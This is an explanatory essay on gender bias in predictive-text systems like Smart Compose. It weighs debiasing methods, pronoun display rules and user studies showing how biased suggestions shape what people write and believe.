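If the association sits in a few components, a developer could change those and leave the rest of the model alone. Many components multiply an input vector k by a matrix of weights W. Suppose k represents "nurse" and the developer wants the output v* in place of the current Wk. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

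Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. The output for any other input j also changes, by (k · j)/(k · k) times the same amount. If this ratio is 0.9 for "midwife" and 0.4 for "mother", their outputs get 90 percent and 40 percent of the correction. The change is probably welcome for "midwife" but not for "mother".

The developer first has to find the component to change. Vig and colleagues found the effects of gender bias concentrated in specific parts of a model, and in 2026 Trinley and colleagues located directions for stereotypes in six newer models. Both studies changed a model's internal state while it ran, without permanently editing its weights, so they indicate where an edit might work but not how well.

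Trinley and colleagues' results also suggest that an edit aimed at a stereotype could damage the model's use of stated pronouns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions they had learned for retrieving a person's stated pronoun scored 0.94 on a test designed to isolate stereotypes, higher than the 0.81 of the directions learned for stereotypes. A sensible test of such an edit would therefore include sentences that state a person's pronoun.

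### Asking the model to avoid stereotypes

Models that follow instructions can be steered with much less effort, by changing the prompt. Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, did this for pronoun choice on the Winogender sentences. In one version, they asked for an answer free of bias and gender stereotypes. In another, they also had the model first consider how to fill the blank without stereotyping. In a third, they asked for an x percent chance of female pronouns, where x was the percentage of women in the occupation according to US labour statistics.

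Ganguli and colleagues measured the result as the correlation ρ between the model's probability of using a female pronoun for an occupation and the share of women in that occupation. When ρ is 0, the model's pronouns do not follow the share of women. The researchers point out that this can happen if the model divides its probability evenly between "he" and "she" or gives most of it to neutral pronouns.

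A correlation of 1 requires only that the model's probability of "she" rise in a straight line with the share of women in each occupation, so it need not be the perfect reflection of employment statistics they take it to be. A model would also score 1 if that probability rose only from 0.45 for the most male occupation to 0.55 for the most female one.

*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) varied how specific the instructions were, from asking for an unbiased answer to telling the model to use a gender-neutral pronoun. A model that succeeds only with the most specific instruction may be following it without recognising the stereotype. The researchers also asked for biased answers, to test whether a model responds to the meaning of an instruction. Anyone who controls the prompt can likewise steer a model towards or away from bias.

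Instructions don't remove the association a model has learned, so their effect can depend on the model and the wording, as Leidinger and Rogers found with their safety instruction. The prompt also contains the email's own text, including the kind of irrelevant sentence that changed models' pronouns in Kumar and colleagues' tests. Smart Compose's 2019 model was a plain text predictor and could not have followed instructions.

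### How well the methods work on newer models

The clearest measurements of the drawbacks of changing the model come from recurrent networks, which developers would no longer choose for a new product. There is less evidence on later models, and it is less direct.

Text augmentation is the method most recently tested on language models. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) applied a context-aware version to five models and reports that it consistently reduced bias while preserving language quality. The bias scores stopped improving after 75 to 85 passes through the debiasing text, which the researchers take as a sign that the models learned stable, debiased representations and did not overfit.

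A plateau shows that further training on the same text would change little, but the model could still respond differently to a differently worded prompt. The paper's comparison with earlier methods also uses BERT and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019, so it cannot show which method would work best on a current assistant.

The 2026 proof about erasure by He and colleagues applies to vectors of any kind, including those in current language models, but they measured the drawbacks of erasure using images. Trinley and colleagues worked with fairly recent language models but did not repair them.

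Ordinary post-training is also an intervention, even if its developers did not have pronouns in mind. It raised the odds of female characters in OLMo 3's stories, but having more female characters overall does not by itself weaken the link between occupation and gender.

Qian and colleagues' weak penalty is the best example of how a debiasing method can fail outside the test it was designed for. A convincing evaluation for phrase suggestions would use occupations and sentence forms not used in the debiasing, including sentences that mention other people with other pronouns and cases such as "my mother" where the pronoun should not change. It would also report how often suggestions match what people write, as Google did for Smart Compose, because damage to rare words barely shows in perplexity.

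### Equal odds, the workforce or a neutral pronoun

Every method pushes the model toward some balance between male and female words, even if its developers never chose one. Augmenting the training data with a full gender-swapped copy pushes the model toward equal odds, as does Qian and colleagues' penalty. Equal odds keep the model from passing on a stereotype, but they don't reflect real differences in the gender makeup of occupations.

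A developer who preferred the labour-force baseline could change the penalty so that it is zero at the chosen ratio:

|log P(she) − log P(he) − τ|, with τ = log(share of women / share of men)

For hairdressers in the United States, 92 percent of whom are women, τ would be 2.44. The program would have to identify the occupation each sentence is about and look up its figure. It would also have to select which country's workforce to use, since English speakers in many countries use Gmail.

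Substitution in the training text is less flexible. If women make up a share f of the pronouns for an occupation, and the program swaps each document with probability r, the new share is:

f′ = f(1 − r) + (1 − f)r

With f at 0.8, r = 0.5 gives equal odds, and r = 0.25 gives 0.65. No value of r gives more than 0.8. Swapping can therefore reduce or reverse a skew, but it cannot match a workforce more skewed than the text. This matters for occupations such as hairdressing if the text underrepresents the women who do the job.

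There is a stronger objection to matching the model's pronoun probabilities to the workforce in a system like Smart Compose, which shows only the most probable suggestion. If the model gives "her" a probability of 92 percent for hairdressers and 55 percent for a nearly balanced occupation, users see "her" every time for both. The suggestions would never refer to a hairdresser as a man, even though the probabilities were realistic.

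A neutral pronoun avoids the choice between "he" and "she". A developer can ask the model to use neutral pronouns, as in the most specific instruction in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*. For English, this seems the best of the three targets, provided the model uses them only when the text doesn't indicate the person's gender.

### Why a model with equal odds still needs a display rule

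Suppose a perfect repair has made Smart Compose give "him" and "her" equal probability. In the invented investor example, the two words had a combined probability of 0.60, so each now has 0.30, which is above the triggering threshold of 0.20. The screen has room for only one suggestion, so the program has to break the tie. If it always takes the first word in its list, and "him" comes first, it will still suggest "him" for every investor.

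In practice, the two pronouns would not tie exactly. With λ = 0.1, Qian and colleagues reduced the template bias to 0.013. A log-odds gap of that size would split the 0.60 into 0.302 for one pronoun and 0.298 for the other, and beam search would always show the more likely one. If the remaining gap favoured "him" for most occupations, the repaired model would suggest "him" for most of them.

Personalisation can also tip the suggestions towards one gender when the global model gives "he" and "she" equal probability. The personal model learns from the user's own emails, which nobody has debiased, so any preference in them determines which pronoun ranks higher.

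Even if the model gave both gendered pronouns equal odds, Google would still need a rule for what to display. Picking one at random would misgender half of the people concerned. Google could instead show both, suggest "them" or withhold the phrase.

Debiasing could still make a milder rule than the blanket ban workable. For example, the program could show a gendered pronoun only if it holds at least 90 percent of the combined probability of "him" and "her". With an ordinary model, this rule would still allow pronouns that match the strongest occupational stereotypes. With a model trained on swapped text, an occupation alone would give each pronoun about 50 percent, so the program would show neither. "My mother" would still give "her" 99 percent, so the program would show it.

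The same rule would fail with a repair that evens out the probabilities of all pronouns. With the penalty of 0.3 in the invented example, "her" after "my mother" has a probability of only 69 percent, so the writer would lose that suggestion too. The program would also have to apply the 90 percent limit to the pronoun's own probability, because probable opening words can raise the score of the whole phrase.

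## How gendered suggestions affect what people write

Writers decide what goes into their emails, even though Google can control what Smart Compose suggests. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (final version April 2026), Connor Baumler and Hal Daumé tested how much suggestions influence such decisions by giving people different gendered suggestions for the same writing task.

### Seven stories on a phone keyboard

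Baumler and Daumé recruited 500 people online and asked each to continue seven story openings on a phone, writing at least 100 characters per opening. They gave 100 people a keyboard without suggestions and 400 a keyboard that offered up to three likely next words, as ordinary phones do. After they excluded people who dropped out or failed an attention check, 414 participants remained, 340 with suggestions and 74 without. The final dataset contains 2,865 stories.

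The suggestions came from Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open model from Meta. A hidden prompt set the gender the model should give a character, so the suggestions within a story were all pro-stereotypical or all anti-stereotypical. The type varied at random between a participant's stories, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess.

One story began "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that", and another began with a new president's first 100 days. A third introduced Detective John Wilson's partner. In a wedding story, either Joe or Sherry was "happy to be marrying" someone, and the researchers counted a partner of a different gender as pro-stereotypical. The remaining openings specified the character's gender and tested personality traits.

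A larger language model then read the finished stories and judged each character's gender from pronouns, names and other words. For every anti-stereotypical character, participants wrote this many pro-stereotypical ones:

| Character | No suggestions | Pro-stereotypical suggestions | Anti-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.33 | 7.56 | 1.23 |
| President | 14.67 | 34.33 | 2.38 |
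| Detective's partner | 6.44 | 10.29 | 1.37 |
| Joe's partner | 12.00 | 11.17 | 3.00 |
| Sherry's partner | 5.67 | 8.25 | 1.44 |

No ratio is below 1. Even when the keyboard suggested only female doctors, participants wrote about slightly more male doctors than female ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The ratios leave out stories that never reveal the character's gender, and there were many of these. Together with the published test statistics, they imply the following counts for doctors and presidents:

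| Character and suggestions | Male | Female | Gender not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, none | 19 | 3 | 51 |
| Doctor, male | 68 | 9 | 82 |
| Doctor, female | 43 | 35 | 97 |
| President, none | 44 | 3 | 27 |
| President, male | 103 | 3 | 70 |
| President, female | 57 | 24 | 81 |

Fifty-nine percent of the stories had a male president, both with male suggestions and with no suggestions. The ratio of male to female presidents was higher with male suggestions (34.33, compared with 14.67) because that group wrote more stories, 176 compared with 74, while each group had only three female presidents.

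Female suggestions had a clearer effect, which differed between the two stories. For doctors, they raised the share of stories with a female character from 4 to 20 percent and barely changed the share with a male character. For presidents, they mainly lowered the share with a male character, from 59 to 35 percent. The share with a female president rose from 4 to 15 percent, and half of the stories did not state the president's gender.

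### The acceptance gap

When the character was a doctor, president or detective, participants more often rejected suggested words that would have made the character female than words that would have made the character male. The gap was 0.48 standard deviations for detectives, 0.44 for presidents and 0.18 for doctors.

The significance tests behind these figures count every suggested word separately, more than 1,000 of them for doctors. A participant who wanted a male doctor could reject "she" several times in one story, so the evidence is weaker than the number of words implies. However, the finished stories show the same gap. 59 percent had a male president when the keyboard suggested one, but only 15 percent had a female president when it suggested one.

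Baumler and Daumé used the detective story to estimate what a less extreme keyboard would achieve. Among partners whose gender was stated, a ratio of 10.29 men to one woman means that 1/11.29, or 8.9 percent, were women. With female suggestions, the ratio of 1.37 gives 42.2 percent. If the keyboard suggests a woman in a share x of stories and a man in the rest, a straight line between the two results gives:

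share of women written = 8.9% + x × (42.2% − 8.9%)

In 2023, 26.3 percent of detectives in the United States were women. A developer might therefore make the keyboard suggest a woman 26.3 percent of the time, but participants would be expected to write fewer:

| Share of stories with female suggestions | Expected share of female detectives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.9% |
| 26.3% | 17.7% |
| 50% | 25.5% |
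| 52.2% | 26.3% |
| 100% | 42.2% |

To make 26.3 percent of the detectives in the finished stories female, the keyboard would have to suggest a woman 52.2 percent of the time, about twice the labour-force baseline. No rate of suggesting women would produce equal numbers of female and male detectives.

The estimate applies to a keyboard that suggests only one gender per story. Baumler and Daumé suspect that female suggestions would have even less effect if "he" appeared beside "she", because a writer could tap the stereotypical word without typing it.

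The gap seems to depend partly on what people believe. Participants rated how competent their ten closest friends considered men and women, a question meant to make honest answers easier. Those who reported that women were seen as more competent wrote more female detectives when the keyboard suggested them. Participants' own gender made no significant difference. People with only elementary English replaced suggestions less often than everyone else, so a biased keyboard may influence them more.

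Participants sometimes accepted the model's suggestion of a female character but not the personality it gave her. In some president stories, the model suggested a threatening woman, which went against stereotypes about both the president's gender and personality. Participants responded by writing more benevolent female presidents, just as they did when the model suggested benevolent ones.

### What follows for a pronoun filter

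A pronoun filter leaves the choice of pronoun to the writer. Participants who wrote without suggestions made 19 doctors male and three female, which gives little reason to expect a filter to balance the genders in people's writing. The filter does remove any influence the model's pronoun suggestions have towards the stereotype, but that influence may have been small, because pro-stereotypical suggestions did not significantly change the characters' gender compared with no suggestions.

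Some biased suggestions might produce more balanced text than no suggestions. When people wrote without suggestions, 13.4 percent of the detectives' partners whose gender was stated were women. According to the formula, a keyboard would exceed that figure if it suggested a woman in more than about 14 percent of stories. A keyboard that matched the US workforce would therefore lead to somewhat more female detectives than one that suggested nothing. This counts against the filter only if its purpose is to change what people write, but Google's main concern was misgendering.

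This inference calls for caution, most obviously because the group without suggestions was small. It had only three female presidents, and one more would have lowered the ratio from 14.67 to 11. A standard 95 percent interval calculated from the counts ranges from male suggestions halving the odds of a male president to multiplying them by twelve. The ratio also rose with pro-stereotypical suggestions for four of the five characters, as one would expect if these suggestions had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

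The evidence of an effect is more direct for doctors. With male suggestions, the share of stories with a male doctor rose from 26 to 43 percent, though the p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.052, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The ratio of male to female doctors hardly changed because female doctors, though few, also became more common. Baumler and Daumé think the share of male doctors may have risen because people without suggestions stated the doctor's gender less often, leaving it out in 70 percent of stories, compared with 52 percent for people who saw male suggestions.

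Writers who aren't offered a gendered pronoun may use neither "he" nor "she". Someone who gets no suggestion after "The doctor said that" may continue with "my results were fine". Filtering gendered pronouns might therefore reduce how often people write about men without increasing how often they write about women.

The group without suggestions also only approximates people who use a filtered system. Those participants saw an empty row, whereas Smart Compose still suggests phrases without gendered pronouns. If it suggested "my results were fine", even more writers might leave out the doctor's gender. A better test would add a group that used the same model with only the gendered pronouns removed.

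The detective story is also a poor model for a pronoun filter because the words that most often settled the partner's gender were "Steve" and "Sarah", which the filter would allow. In the doctor and president stories, nearly all the words that settled gender were pronouns, so those stories are more informative about the filter. Male suggestions appear to have led to more male doctors but had no visible effect on the number of male presidents.

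The experiment differs from Gmail most in that its participants wrote about invented people. Baumler and Daumé acknowledge that a suggestion is unlikely to change the gender a writer gives to a real doctor. In Google's example, the writer is about to meet the investor and probably knows whether "him" is right. Emails about someone the writer has not met, or about "the successful candidate" for a job, are closer to the experiment's stories. If the filter changes what people write, it probably does so mostly in emails like these.

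Paid participants may also rely on suggestions more than people do in their own emails, so the experiment may overstate the influence of suggestions. The keyboard displayed a warning the first time someone took more than 90 percent of a story's words from the suggestions, and 28.5 percent of the participants with suggestions saw it. But the experiment tested single-word suggestions, while Smart Compose offers phrases, and there is some evidence that phrases influence writers more.

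### Single words and whole phrases

That evidence comes from research on predictability. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) compared image captions that people wrote with different kinds of suggestions. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words the system had not predicted. Arnold (2020) reports in a dissertation on this research that phrase suggestions made writing even more predictable than word suggestions did.

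Suggested phrases can also carry a bias that suggested single words do not. For *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) trained a text predictor on restaurant reviews, with an equal number for each star rating. They compared its suggestions with what reviewers had written. At the start of a sentence, people judged the suggested phrase more positive than the original in 164 of 263 cases. The researchers found no clear difference when they repeated the comparison with single words.

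A single-word suggestion can express gender if it is a pronoun such as "him", but a pronoun is easier to accept by accident when it is part of a suggested phrase than when it is suggested alone. Someone who accepts "Did you want to meet him" may have wanted the first five words and not looked closely at the last.

### Suggestions that changed sentiment, opinion and style

In the second part of their 2018 study, Arnold and colleagues tested whether biased suggestions lead people to write biased reviews. They asked 38 people to write about four restaurants they had visited, including some they had liked and some they hadn't. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two. The researchers described the suggestions as time-saving "shortcuts" so that participants would not take them as instructions.

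Other people then rated the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones. This difference was about three quarters as large as the effect of one more star in the participant's rating of the restaurant. The amount of negative content did not change significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average.

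These participants were describing real experiences, so the study usefully complements the fiction in *When Stereotypes GTG*. Suggestions still changed how people described a restaurant. But a diner can honestly call the same meal "good" or "fantastic", while a writer who knows the person has no similar choice of pronoun. The experiment is therefore better evidence that suggestions could affect how a writer describes a nurse than that they could change "him" to "her".

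In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others used an assistant similar to Smart Compose, with a hidden prompt to argue for one side. Whenever a participant paused, the assistant displayed at least two suggested sentences, which they could accept word by word with the Tab key.

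The assistant's position affected what people wrote and what they said about social media in a later survey. Jakesch and colleagues chose conditions that made an effect likely. They made the assistant strongly one-sided, repeating the hidden instruction before the participant's latest sentence so that the model would not follow the participant's argument instead. They also picked a subject on which they did not expect people to have entrenched views.

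Later experiments found similar effects on more contentious topics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the position of the assistant they had used. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Science News' coverage of the study's publication in March 2026.

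Most participants did not notice the bias or its influence on them, and warning them before or after the task did not reduce the effect. The suggestions also influenced people more when they came from the assistant than when they appeared as static text, so part of the effect came from writing with the assistant. If gendered suggestions worked the same way, a caution like the one on Google's help page would do little to protect writers.

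Baumler and Daumé found no comparable change in beliefs. Participants' answers about how people see men and women did not differ clearly between those who had seen suggestions and those who had not. But each participant who saw suggestions saw both pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones, so any effects could have cancelled out.

Suggestions can also change style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people from India and the United States write about their own cultures, with and without suggestions from a model that favoured Western norms. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western and saved the American participants more effort than the Indian participants. Default pronouns could have a similarly uneven effect, since a writer whose investors are mostly women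 would get fewer usable suggestions from a model that predicts "him".

### Are stereotypes harder to change?

Baumler and Daumé contrast their results with those of this earlier work, in which suggestions steered people in more than one direction. They propose that stereotypes are more firmly held than opinions about restaurants or social media, and that single words have less influence than sentences.

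Among doctors whose gender participants stated, female suggestions raised the share of women from 14 to 45 percent. Pro-stereotypical suggestions had little effect, but they also had little room to have one, since 94 percent of the presidents whose gender participants stated were already male.

Log odds partly allow for the 100% limit because they keep rising as the percentage approaches it. For doctors, female suggestions lowered the log odds of a male character by 1.64, while male suggestions raised them by only 0.18. For presidents, female suggestions lowered them by 1.82 and male suggestions raised them by 0.85. The effects are still unequal on this scale, so the limit does not seem to fully explain the difference. However, the increases are very uncertain because the group without suggestions included only a handful of women.

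Every participant in the restaurant study had suggestions, so the difference between 1.22 and 0.98 could mean that positive phrases made reviews warmer, that negative phrases made them cooler, or both. A filter's effect depends on how writing with biased suggestions compares with writing with none, so the small group without suggestions in *When Stereotypes GTG* is very important.

### How masculine wording affects readers

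A pronoun can also affect the people who read or hear it. In *When He Doesn't Mean You*, Stout and Dasgupta (2011) tested how people respond to job descriptions that refer to workers only with masculine words. In one study, 151 women and 99 men took part in a mock job interview. A male interviewer described the job and the workplace using masculine terms, terms that included both women and men, or neutral terms such as "one".

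Florida Tech's *95 Gender Neutral Language* summarises research in which women who encountered masculine wording felt more left out, felt less motivated to do the job and identified with it less than women who encountered inclusive or neutral wording. Men did not respond this way. In a further study, Stout and Dasgupta recorded 98 women during a mock interview and had raters judge from their body language how positive and interested they seemed.

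Rosenberger and Claypool (2023), in *The impact of gender-exclusive language on women's anticipated ostracism*, replicated the main result in a preregistered comparison of masculine and inclusive job descriptions with a large sample of women. Women who read the masculine version again expected more exclusion at work, saw more sexism and reported less motivation and identification. In an exploratory analysis, women who considered the wording sexist also expected more exclusion, which predicted lower motivation. This sequence is plausible, but the experiment varied only the wording, so it cannot establish that perceived sexism led women to expect exclusion or that expecting exclusion reduced their motivation.

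These studies concern "he" used to mean anyone, including the woman reading it. "Do you want to meet him?" refers to one investor and excludes nobody if that investor is a man. The findings apply more directly when a manager emails a draft job advertisement saying the new engineer "will present his work every month". A filter would stop Smart Compose from suggesting "his", but the manager could still type it, and applicants would then read the same sentence.

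The filter would help those applicants if it led the manager to write "will present work every month" instead. The manager would not have to add "her", because neutral wording avoided the harm of masculine wording in Stout and Dasgupta's research. The doctor stories give some reason to think that people leave gender out more often when they don't see gendered suggestions, but no study here traced the effect of a suggestion through the writer's text to the reader.

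A woman who types about an engineer and sees "him" suggested has read the word even if she rejects it, which was the concern Van Pelt raised in 2018. The experiments with one-sided writing assistants make it plausible that such suggestions have some influence on attitudes. However, those assistants argued for a position, and Stout and Dasgupta's participants heard a job described in masculine terms throughout. A single grey "him" at the end of a phrase is a much weaker stimulus, and any harm would more likely come from seeing it hundreds of times over months of email than from one message.
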